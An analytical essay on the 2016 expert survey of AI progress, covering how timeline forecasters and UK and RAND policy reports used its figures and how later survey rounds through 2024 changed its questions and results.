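The answers are also hard to use. If progress were a sum of separate contributions, halving algorithmic progress could cut the total by 50% only if algorithms were responsible for all of it. Hardware would then have contributed nothing, yet respondents thought a smaller fall in its cost would have reduced progress just as much. The answers make sense if the inputs depend on one another, for instance because cheap hardware lets researchers try more ideas. Respondents could also have given these answers if they judged each input without thinking about the others. A modeller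 would need to know which explanation is right before using the numbers.

By 2020, modellers also had measurements of some of the same quantities. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to train a program to a fixed standard of image recognition halved about every 16 months, a rate modellers can extrapolate directly.

Researchers' opinions on inputs were later used again in a different form. For *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, the AI Futures Project asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants but no more computing power. Most said somewhat faster.

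### What current models use instead

The AI Futures Project now publishes regular forecasts based mainly on measurements of existing AI systems. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model for *AI 2027*, largely because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated.

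In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) described METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete as the best single piece of evidence on the automation of coding. After new results, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The forecasters also considered expert opinion, but gave it little weight. Some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research even sooner than the forecasters did, while many others expected it later. The forecasters still took the earlier predictions into account, arguing that if nobody at the companies thought coding could be automated by 2029, that would be a good reason to expect it not to happen. Scott Alexander had similarly used the 2016 survey to show that some researchers took early dates seriously.

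METR's measurements do not settle how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an Automated Coder, so in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on company revenue and on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Each author then chose weights for the three methods, so their overall forecast is a mixture.

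The uplift method is simple enough to work through. It assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift at which coding counts as automated, and *d* is the doubling time, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. These give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028.

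Surveys help to set two of these three numbers. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, staff put their coding uplift at 4 on average. Seven months earlier, staff surveys had put it at 1.25, so uplift minus one had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Kokotajlo and his colleagues adjusted the doubling time to about three and a half months, because a new Anthropic model was unusually strong for its date. That doubling time and the staff's own figure of 4 give an Automated Coder around mid-2027, a year earlier than Kokotajlo's estimates do.

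They did not accept the staff's answers at face value. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, and with an uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of 5 months, the date moves to about May 2029. Anthropic's staff were probably overestimating the benefit, while METR thought its own study underestimated it because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. This resembles the dispute over who answered the 2016 survey, though here researchers can compare the opinions with a direct measurement. A steady overestimate also distorts a growth rate less than it distorts a single figure, because it affects both the earlier and later estimates.

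Respondents to Anthropic's survey described their own recent work, while the 2016 respondents had to forecast decades ahead. Modellers now rely much less on such long-range forecasts to estimate dates.

In November, the group moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these estimates into a 1.7-times speed-up from AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

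They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is an AI good enough that a company would choose it over the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They used several methods to reach these dates, including keeping only the simulated futures from their model that matched the 1.7 estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Extending the trend in self-reported uplift gave mid-2028, though they warned that the self-reports might be too optimistic.

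A Superhuman AI Researcher is a much lower bar than HLMI because it would not need to drive a truck or perform surgery. But the 2016 respondents expected AI researcher to be the last of the four listed jobs that machines could do, and under the fixed-years framing they gave a median 0% chance that machines could do it by 2026, ten years later. If Lifland and his colleagues are right, the respondents were badly wrong about their own occupation, and a model that used their ranking of jobs would have been wrong too.

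The November forecast depends heavily on one piece of evidence that outsiders cannot fully inspect. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company had redacted the most important data as proprietary. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought shorter timelines were justified, but his *Quickly, There’s No Time* put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

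In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the measurements. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, and that AI performs much worse on the messy work inside companies. He writes that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. However, his data come mainly from OpenAI and Google, while METR's estimate concerns Anthropic, which has published less detail about its own use of AI.

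## Citations in government and think-tank reports

Timeline modellers could treat the survey as one forecast among several and give it a small weight. Briefings for politicians have less room for detail, and a single date is easier to use than a set of probability curves. Grace and colleagues wrote in their abstract that adapting public policy requires anticipating advances in AI, and that their results would "inform discussion amongst researchers and policymakers". A citation in a briefing is enough to meet that aim, but it does not show that the survey changed a policy.

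The House of Commons Library, which prepares briefings for members of Parliament, cited the survey's preprint in late 2017, within months of its release. In its 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence?*, the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network used the survey to criticise a House of Lords committee. In April 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that advises on public policy, reviewed methods for forecasting AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

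The table shows which figures the think tank and the RAND team quoted. HLMI is the forecast for all tasks, and FAOL is the forecast for all occupations.

| Document | Date | Figure quoted | Question | Is the gap between HLMI and FAOL mentioned? | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Entrepreneurs Network | 2018 | 50% within 45 years, with dates for six tasks and jobs | HLMI and narrower tasks | Not beside the 45-year figure | Peers may be overlooking an existential risk |
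| Sarma and colleagues, summary | 2026 | 2047 and 2116, from the 2023 round | HLMI and FAOL | Yes, but with a wrong description of FAOL | Expert forecasts have moved earlier |
| Sarma and colleagues, chapter on methods | 2026 | 2047 and 2060, from the 2023 and 2022 rounds | HLMI and FAOL | Yes, but with a wrong definition of HLMI | Answers depend on how a question is worded |
| Sarma and colleagues, appendix | 2026 | 2061, from the 2016 survey | HLMI | No | A long-run shift towards earlier dates |

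### Dates for a debate about jobs

The Commons Library cited the survey in a briefing that deals at length with automation. Its sources on automation include the Oxford study *The Future of Employment*, reports by PwC, Deloitte and the OECD, and a speech by the Bank of England's chief economist. The survey paper appears directly between an Accenture report on AI and economic growth and a New Scientist article on automation and jobs in smaller cities.

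Respondents to the survey estimated when particular jobs could be automated, such as truck driving (2027) and retail sales (2031). A minister planning retraining could not use those dates directly, because they mark when automation becomes feasible, and employers may take years after that to buy and install the machines.

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base workforce policy on observable effects, such as lost jobs and changes in productivity, instead of forecasts. They argue that economic effects usually come later than the technology, which leaves time to watch and respond. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. They add that AI may spread faster, since software reaches users almost instantly and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A labour ministry that followed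 their advice would not need either of the survey's long-range dates.

### The same date on both sides of an argument

The House of Lords committee on AI reported in *AI in the UK* (April 2018) that many AI researchers and others in the field thought Hollywood films and sensational journalism had given the public too negative a view of AI. Witnesses said such stories drew attention to threats that were "still remote", such as superintelligent AI, and away from more immediate problems. Some feared a backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

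One of the two witnesses the committee cited on remote threats was Toby Walsh, whose own poll of AI experts had given the same date as the 2016 survey, 2061. Walsh evidently knew that date and still called the threat remote.

In this part of their report, the peers relied on testimony and a poll of the British public, in which only 9% of people had heard the term "machine learning". They cited no poll of AI researchers there. They concluded that the Government should build public confidence in AI and explain its risks.

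The Entrepreneurs Network replied that by concentrating on the mundane, the peers might be "missing the existential risk in the room". It named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates as people who were worried, then cited what it called a robust survey of AI experts, which gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks in 45 years. That forecast makes it plausible that such AI will arrive within the lifetime of many people now living, but it doesn't indicate whether the result would be dangerous. The survey's 5% figure for an "extremely bad" outcome is much more relevant to that question.

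The disagreement is therefore partly about whether 45 years is a long time. Suppose that a government discounts future economic losses at 3% a year, so that a loss *t* years away counts for 1/1.03^*t* of its full size. A loss that arrives with HLMI, 45 years after the survey, then counts for about 26% of its size:

1/1.03⁴⁵ ≈ 0.26

If the government took the forecast for FAOL instead, the loss would be 122 years away and would count for less than 3%:

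1/1.03¹²² ≈ 0.027

An official who used the jobs question would have a much better reason to call the threat remote than one who used the tasks question. Many philosophers would reject discounting the deaths of future people in this way, and if they are right, the date matters far less. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions because they differ in their values, constraints and tolerance for risk.

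The Entrepreneurs Network also copied a mistake from the abstract by Grace and colleagues. It wrote that experts expected AI to outperform humans in many activities in the next ten years, but three of its six examples were more than ten years away: working in retail (2031), writing a bestseller (2049) and performing surgery (2053). The abstract gives the same six examples for the same claim. The think tank also repeated the abstract's 45-year estimate for tasks but left out the 120-year estimate for jobs, which appears later in the same sentence.

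The think tank also claimed that a few dozen experts saw a 100% chance of human-level AI before 2050, which cannot have come from the paper. Scott Alexander had made the same exaggerated claim on Slate Star Codex in 2017, and the wording is so similar that the think tank's writer probably took it from his post.

### An early entry in a series of surveys

In their 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues list the 2016 survey among the major surveys but take their headline dates from the 2022 and 2023 rounds. They give the 2016 survey's median date, 2061, only in a historical appendix.

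The review also cites the 2016 survey and the 2023 round by their journal publication years, as "Grace et al. (2018)" and "Grace et al., 2025". Its summary calls the 2023 round the most recent large-scale expert survey as of early 2026 and gives its year only in a footnote. A reader who skipped the footnote might assume the forecasts were a few months old, but the researchers had answered in October 2023, more than two years before the review came out.

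The appendix cites Müller and Bostrom's survey, the 2016 survey and the 2023 round as evidence that surveys show "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates", but the forecast dates in these surveys do not get consistently earlier. The table adds the 2022 round and the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Survey | Year asked | 50% date for human-level AI | Years away when asked | 50% date for FAOL |
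|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | About 27 | Not asked |
| 2016 survey | 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 round | 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 round | 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI was 21 years later in the 2016 survey than in Müller and Bostrom's. The 2016 survey's stricter definition of HLMI may explain the difference, but if so, the two surveys cannot be treated as part of one trend. The date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Nearly all the change since 2016 happened between 2022 and 2023, so the surveys show one sudden shift.

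The 2016 survey matters even more for the FAOL forecast. Sarma and colleagues report that this forecast moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. But it had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so the net change since 2016 is only 22 years. The HLMI result depends much less on the starting year, since the change is 14 years from 2016 and 13 years from 2022.

The 2016 survey helps with a question that Sarma and colleagues leave open. They cite research by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were asked. The 2023 forecast of 2047 was 24 years away, so Sarma and colleagues wonder whether researchers were reacting to real progress or repeating the old habit. That habit would have put the 2016 respondents' 50% date between 2031 and 2041, but they gave 2061, and the 2022 respondents' date was still 38 years away.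 The forecasts in this series therefore entered the 15-to-25-year range only in 2023. This is some evidence that researchers changed their minds because of events, although it does not show that their new date is accurate.

### Two wrong definitions

In their summary, Sarma and colleagues correctly describe HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task. But when they discuss the survey's wording effects in their methods chapter, they give Müller and Bostrom's definition instead, which is AI that can do most jobs as well as an ordinary person.

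The survey defines HLMI as covering every task, so full automation of labour (FAOL) should come no later than HLMI. The 69-year gap between the two forecasts in the 2023 round is therefore a sign that the answers are inconsistent. Because of the mistake, a reader of this chapter would think HLMI only required AI to do most professions as well as a typical person, and would take the gap for an ordinary difference between an easier goal and a harder one.

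In the summary, Sarma and colleagues make a different mistake. They write that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey asked only about feasibility.

A policymaker who believed the summary could conclude that human-level AI will not affect jobs until 69 years after it is invented. That would be a much longer delay than the two to four decades that Sarma and colleagues cite for electricity. The respondents did not forecast this delay, although some may have had adoption in mind despite their instructions.

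Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models drafted most of their text, and that the drafts sometimes mixed up distinct concepts. Each of the four authors then checked every reference. Someone checking a reference can easily confirm that the paper exists and contains the number 2047, yet miss that a definition belongs to another survey. Language models may not have caused the error, though, since Grace and colleagues overlooked the same difference in definitions when they called Walsh's question almost identical to their own.

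### How RAND weighs expert surveys

Sarma and colleagues treat the date a survey predicts and the change in that date over time as separate kinds of evidence. They call a signal robust if it is consistent and comes from independent sources, which does not guarantee that it is accurate. They rate the robustness of specific timeline predictions "Low", because nobody has a track record of predicting AGI and small changes in assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. They rate the shift in forecasts towards earlier dates "High", the same as trends in computing power and investment.

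It makes sense to trust the change more than the date. By their account, different framings of the same question can move an answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. Suppose that the wording adds a fixed error *b* to the date respondents really have in mind, which is *x*₁ in one round and *x*₂ in the next. The error disappears when one date is subtracted from the other:

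(*x*₂ + *b*) − (*x*₁ + *b*) = *x*₂ − *x*₁

This works only if *b* stays the same. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and the 2023 round had 2,778, so at least 2,040 of the 2023 respondents had not answered in 2022. If they differed in their optimism or read the question differently, that could explain part of the shift. Sarma and colleagues point to the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as one solution, because it surveys the same experts repeatedly and can track how each person's views change.

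A single survey cannot show a shift. By RAND's standard, the 2016 survey's forecast of 2061 was weak when Grace and colleagues published it, and its main value now is as a baseline for measuring later changes. Sarma and colleagues use it this way in the appendix, though not very accurately.

Sarma and colleagues place more trust in the shift to earlier dates because prediction platforms and models of computing power moved the same way. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although its questions set a lower bar for AGI. Sarma and colleagues warn, however, that people in forecasting communities and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and so may make the same errors. To show agreement across methods, they also cite an "independent European policy assessment" that put AGI between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. But that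 assessment, which RAND published, was based on a review of the same evidence, so its agreement adds little.

The review's advice to rely less on dates is perhaps its most useful part for policymakers. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan for several possible futures and choose in advance which events would make them reconsider. Their examples include an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research.

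They also argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. Their example is the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by a large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It first appeared in January 2025, needed updates that October and November because AI was advancing so quickly, and was followed by a full second edition in February 2026. By comparison, the first two rounds of the AI Impacts survey were six years apart.

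### Citation and influence

The documents discussed here show that the survey entered policy discussion in Britain and the United States, but not that it changed any policy. None of them is a law, a budget or a record of an official decision, and the passages that quote the survey's figures do not link it to one. A citation shows that someone thought the survey worth mentioning, whereas evidence of influence would have to connect it to a choice, for example through an impact assessment, a budget document or meeting minutes that gave the survey as a reason.

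Sarma and colleagues describe a forecast whose influence is much easier to document than the survey's. Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computing power, became a target for the whole chip industry. By 1994, the Semiconductor Industry Association was using it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms and governments planned research and investment around it. Moore called it more or less a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. An equivalent for the survey would be a government plan that took 2061 as its target or deadline.

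Another test is whether a different figure would have changed the conclusion. Sarma and colleagues would have made the same recommendations without the 2061 date in their appendix, since they advise preparing for a range of futures and say that investment in innovation should continue whatever people believe about timelines. The Entrepreneurs Network relied on the survey more. Its argument would have been noticeably weaker with a figure of 120 years instead of 45, although it could still have cited the concerns of Hawking, Musk and Gates. The think tank was trying to persuade the peers, but its article contains no evidence that it succeeded.

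Forecasts can affect what people recommend. In 2024, RAND researchers ran exercises in which participants responded to an imagined AGI crisis. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. A minister who read only the survey's HLMI date might therefore make different choices from one who read only its FAOL date. These were simulations, however, and Sarma and colleagues think real decision-makers have tended to underuse forecasts. They point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular policy would change the odds.

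Some safety rules also work without a forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe frameworks at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under which each company applies stricter safeguards once a model shows a specific dangerous capability. A regulator who copied this approach would need good tests of AI systems but would not need to know whether HLMI will arrive in 2047 or 2061.

The survey may also have influenced officials indirectly. An official could have learned its figures from Toby Ord's book, Allan Dafoe's research agenda or a newspaper, and then argued for a policy without naming the source. The Entrepreneurs Network seems to have picked up one of the survey's claims from a blog in this way. Such influence would be very hard to trace, because a search for the paper's title would not find it.

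## How the survey shaped its successors from 2019 to 2024

The 2016 survey most clearly influenced other surveys, because later teams copied its questions. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 survey, joined a new survey in 2019. AI Impacts repeated most of the 2016 questionnaire in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

Repeating the survey let AI Impacts track how researchers' opinions changed over eight years, but it also meant keeping some questions that had known faults. For example, respondents gave very different dates for the automation of all tasks (HLMI) and all jobs (FAOL), though these are nearly the same event.

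The table's 2024 figures come from Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian business news site that covered the extinction questions but not the outcome question. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Median for an "extremely bad" outcome | Median for extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 | 5% | Not asked |
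| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2060, with an easier definition | – | 2% | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | – | 10% |

### New wording in 2019

Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. The 2016 sample came from the same two conferences, but Zhang's team rewrote many of the questions. They asked newly contacted researchers about machines that could do almost all tasks, whereas the 2016 question was about machines that could do every task.

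An easier target should arrive sooner, yet the new 50% date was 2060, almost the same as before. Either researchers paid little attention to the definition, or they had come to expect slower progress. There is weak evidence for the second explanation. When the team resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, their 50% date moved from 2061 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant.

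Grace and colleagues report in their 2025 journal paper that the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019. The medians for the other four outcomes hardly changed, apart from a small fall in the neutral one. The new definition or wording probably accounts for at least part of the difference, because the median was 5% again when AI Impacts returned to the original wording in 2022. Respondents may also see machines that do almost everything as less dangerous than machines that do everything.

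The same problem affected a question about safety research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a companion paper from the 2019 survey, found that 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority, and compared this with 47% in 2016. The 2016 questionnaire had defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI. The 2019 survey used a broader description that included making systems more robust and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Few engineers would oppose those goals, so some of the 21-point rise could have come from the change in description.

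AI Impacts later repeated the original question and got 69%, so the rise seems to be real. The 2019 survey alone could not have shown this.

### Back to the 2016 questions

In 2022 AI Impacts kept almost all the 2016 questions, including the definition of HLMI. AI Impacts explained that the 2019 team had changed the wording so much that most of their data was not directly comparable with the 2016 results, especially since small changes in wording can greatly affect the answers.

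The team randomly assigned half of all the authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 to a different survey. From the other half, the team contacted about 4,271 people, and 738 responded. The team also wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 surveys and asked them the same questions as before. Asking the same people again is the best way to tell whether individuals have changed their minds, since answers from a new sample can differ simply because the people are different.

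The main additions were the two questions about extinction or disempowerment.

The HLMI forecast had barely moved from the 2016 survey's date of 2061. For the 2022 survey, AI Impacts first reported a 50% chance within 36.6 years, or by 2059, about two years earlier. The journal paper gives 2060, probably because of rounding. AI Impacts described the forecast as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016, but that includes the six years that had passed between the surveys. The FAOL date had moved 26 years later.

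The team also repeated the questions about how much less progress AI would have made with fewer resources, and the answers had changed a little.

| Change to the past decade | Less progress, median in 2016 | Less progress, median in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 35% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Hardware costs down 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
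| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

Hardware and data gained ten points each, while researchers and funding lost five. This fits a period in which developers improved language models largely by training bigger ones on more text. The evidence is weak, though, because few people answered each version in 2016 and people tend to give round numbers.

### Six venues in 2023

The 2023 round was nearly four times as large. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the team collected author names from five conferences and one journal, instead of two conferences, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 2,778 people responded.

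Before writing to everyone, the team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another 1,003. Those offered money were substantially more likely to respond, so the team offered $50 to everyone else, including those first offered nothing. The team also registered its analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to try several methods and report only the most striking result.

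Adding venues could have changed the results by itself, since people who publish at other conferences may think differently. Grace and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

Most of the new questions were about what AI systems would be like and what harm they might do. Respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. They were most concerned about everyday harms. 86% thought that AI making false information easy to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI making inequality worse. The team did not ask why, so a high rating could mean that respondents thought a scenario was likely, terrible, or both.

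Other respondents estimated whether some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have any of eleven traits. The median answer was at least an even chance for every trait except taking actions to gain power, the trait that matters most to arguments about losing control of AI. Opinion was split on how fast AI should develop. About 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 38% said faster progress, and 27% said the current speed.

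These additions partly address the criticism that the survey focused on doom. Grace also points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that the survey asked half of the respondents about everyday risks before it mentioned extinction.

The largest change was in the forecast dates for HLMI and FAOL, which earlier surveys had also asked about. The 50% date for HLMI was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022, and the 50% date for FAOL was 48 years earlier. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues checked both changes with Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers so that a few outliers can't decide the result. Both changes were statistically significant (*p* = 0.0001 and *p* = 0.0052) among respondents who had given dates for fixed probabilities.

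The test shows that the change was probably not due to chance, but it can't show that the new dates are any better. The wording of the question also still had a large effect. Respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. Both figures are shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022, which suggests that the shift was real.

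The team again extrapolated from the rate of progress that respondents reported in their own areas. The median was 19 years to human level, much closer to the 24-year forecast for HLMI than to the 93-year forecast for FAOL. This slightly supports the HLMI date, but the method estimates each area of AI separately, and HLMI would arrive only when the last area reached human level.

### The 2024 round

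AI Impacts asked the questions again in December 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", and AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The answers were 21 months old by then, and AI had been improving quickly, so they shouldn't be read as researchers' current opinions.

According to Portfolio.hu, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies (10%), then removed the 23% of respondents they had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580. If 23% of those who didn't reply were also invited by mistake, the response rate among the intended researchers was still about 10%.

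AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. The same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023, so the claim fits the previous round better.

The 50% date for HLMI moved five years earlier, to 2042, and the date for FAOL moved 18 years earlier, to 2098. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% to 10%, but this may come from a few answers moving between those two values, since the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

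The share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance is a steadier measure. Across the three versions of the question, it was 51% in 2024, compared with about 47% in 2023 when the three published shares are weighted by number of answers. Concern seems to have grown a little, but much less than the medians suggest.

Portfolio.hu contrasts these figures with a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns. Only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about the harms they see every day. Respondents in 2024 ranked the risks the same way when they rated scenarios. 83% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while under half said the same of either powerful AI with badly set goals or AI causing a catastrophe.

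Respondents were now evenly split on the pace of development, with 34% preferring faster progress and 34% slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%.

The survey's paper warned that its sample probably contained too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Sampling conference authors therefore covered the leading researchers better in 2016 than in 2024, and the survey could have lost some of those with the best view of the newest systems without any change in its method. If these researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the field's true average date is earlier than 2042.

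### Earlier for the whole, later for the parts

Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 forecasts with those from 2016 for 18 individual tasks. The dates had moved earlier for three tasks and later for 15. Among occupations, the dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson also moved later, and only the date for AI researcher moved earlier. Yet by 2023 the date for HLMI, which requires machines to do all of these things, had moved 14 years earlier.

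Part of the explanation may be that the team kept every task from 2016, including any that AI could already do. The 2023 survey only allowed dates from 2023 onwards. If the 2016 respondents expected a task by 2021 and a laboratory managed it in 2019, the 2023 forecast would appear to have moved later even though AI was ahead of schedule.

This can't explain truck driving or surgery, which 2016 respondents had forecast for 2027 and 2053. People may have seen language models improve quickly while robots and driverless vehicles improved slowly, and moved their dates for physical jobs later. But HLMI covers physical work too, so they should also have moved its date later. Perhaps they pictured a very capable chatbot when they considered HLMI, despite its definition.

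Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and for most individual tasks moved earlier. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. The tasks moved one year earlier on average, a small shift compared with 13 years for HLMI.

Opinions on safety changed more consistently.

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
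| Safety research should have more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |
| Russell's argument points to at least a moderately important problem | 70% | 82% | 86% |
| The problem is among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Work on it now is less valuable than other work in AI | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| The intelligence explosion argument is likely or quite likely correct | 29% | 33% | 29% |

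The fourth row matters most for strategists who cited the survey to argue for an early start. By 2023 only 30% of respondents rated work on the problem as less valuable than other work in AI, and 31% rated it as more valuable. Respondents had moved towards the strategists' position but still didn't rank this work above other AI work. In 2024, 72% wanted safety research to have more priority.

These changes are too large to be due to chance. Only 167 people answered the question about safety priority in 2016, so the margin of error was about eight percentage points, but the share rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022. The answers about the intelligence explosion, by contrast, barely changed between rounds.

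### Keeping a question that has a fault

The 2019 team rewrote their questions to fix faults, which meant losing the comparison with earlier rounds. AI Impacts mostly kept its own questions, preserving the comparison but repeating the faults.

The smallest fault carried over from 2016 is a typo in the HLMI question, which put 40 years instead of 50. Grace and colleagues kept it so that the answers would stay comparable with the earlier ones. It probably does little harm, because the team fits a curve to whatever points people give.

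The gap between HLMI and FAOL is more serious, and it remains unexplained after four rounds. It was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Since 2016 the gap has shrunk in years but grown as a ratio. Respondents now expect both events much sooner, so the number of years between them should shrink even if their answers are no more consistent.

| Round | Years until HLMI | Years until FAOL | FAOL wait divided by HLMI wait |
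|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 45 | 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 38 | 142 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 24 | 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 18 | 74 | 4.1 |

Keeping the two questions made this pattern visible. The team could also have tested explanations for the gap by asking old and new versions in the same round. For example, it could have told half of the people forecasting FAOL to assume undisturbed science, as the HLMI question does. The difference between the two halves would have shown how much that instruction matters, and the answers from the half without it would still have been comparable with 2016.

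AI Impacts has used this method to test smaller changes. In 2023 the team wanted to add research on bias in AI models to its examples of safety research, so it showed the new example to half of the respondents. This made no difference to the answers, and the team combined the two groups. It also gave some people a version of the extinction question with a 100-year limit. The median was 5% with or without the limit.

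Errors can also come from how a team treats the answers. Some respondents wrote "never" when the survey asked for a date. In 2022 the team replaced this with the latest year anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. The change hardly affects a 50% date in the 2040s, because both numbers are far beyond it, but it would greatly change the average of the dates.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

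All the headline dates depend on how the team turns thousands of separate answers into one curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, divides this work into fitting a continuous distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions. Both steps involve judgement. In December 2024 AI Impacts published new charts of the 2023 data and released the code as open source, so that others could see how different choices affect the results.

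The curve matters because many respondents never gave a 50% date. Suppose a respondent in the fixed-years framing gives HLMI a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 20% within 40. A straight line passes exactly through these points and reaches 50% after 100 years. A curve with the same chance of success every year misses the points by less than one percentage point, but reaches 50% only after about 124 years. The two curves fit the answers almost equally well, but their 50% dates, which are the ones people quote, are 24 years apart.

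In 2016, the median respondent under the fixed-years framing gave a 30% chance by year 40, so for at least half of that group the 50% date was later than any year they had considered.

The choice between means and medians in the second step seems to matter less. When Zhang and colleagues used medians, the 2016 date moved by only three years.

Someone who wants a single date for human-level AI faces a further choice, which is whether to use only the HLMI answers or to combine them with the FAOL answers. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. If the chance of success is the same every year, the chance that the event has not happened after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/24) for HLMI and 2^(−*t*/93) for FAOL, using the 2023 medians. These simple curves also reach 10% at about the published dates, 2027 and 2037. Giving the two questions equal weight, the combined forecast reaches 50%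 when

2^(−*t*/24) + 2^(−*t*/93) = 1

which happens after about 44 years, in 2067. Weighting each question by its number of respondents (1,714 and 774) gives 34 years, or 2057.

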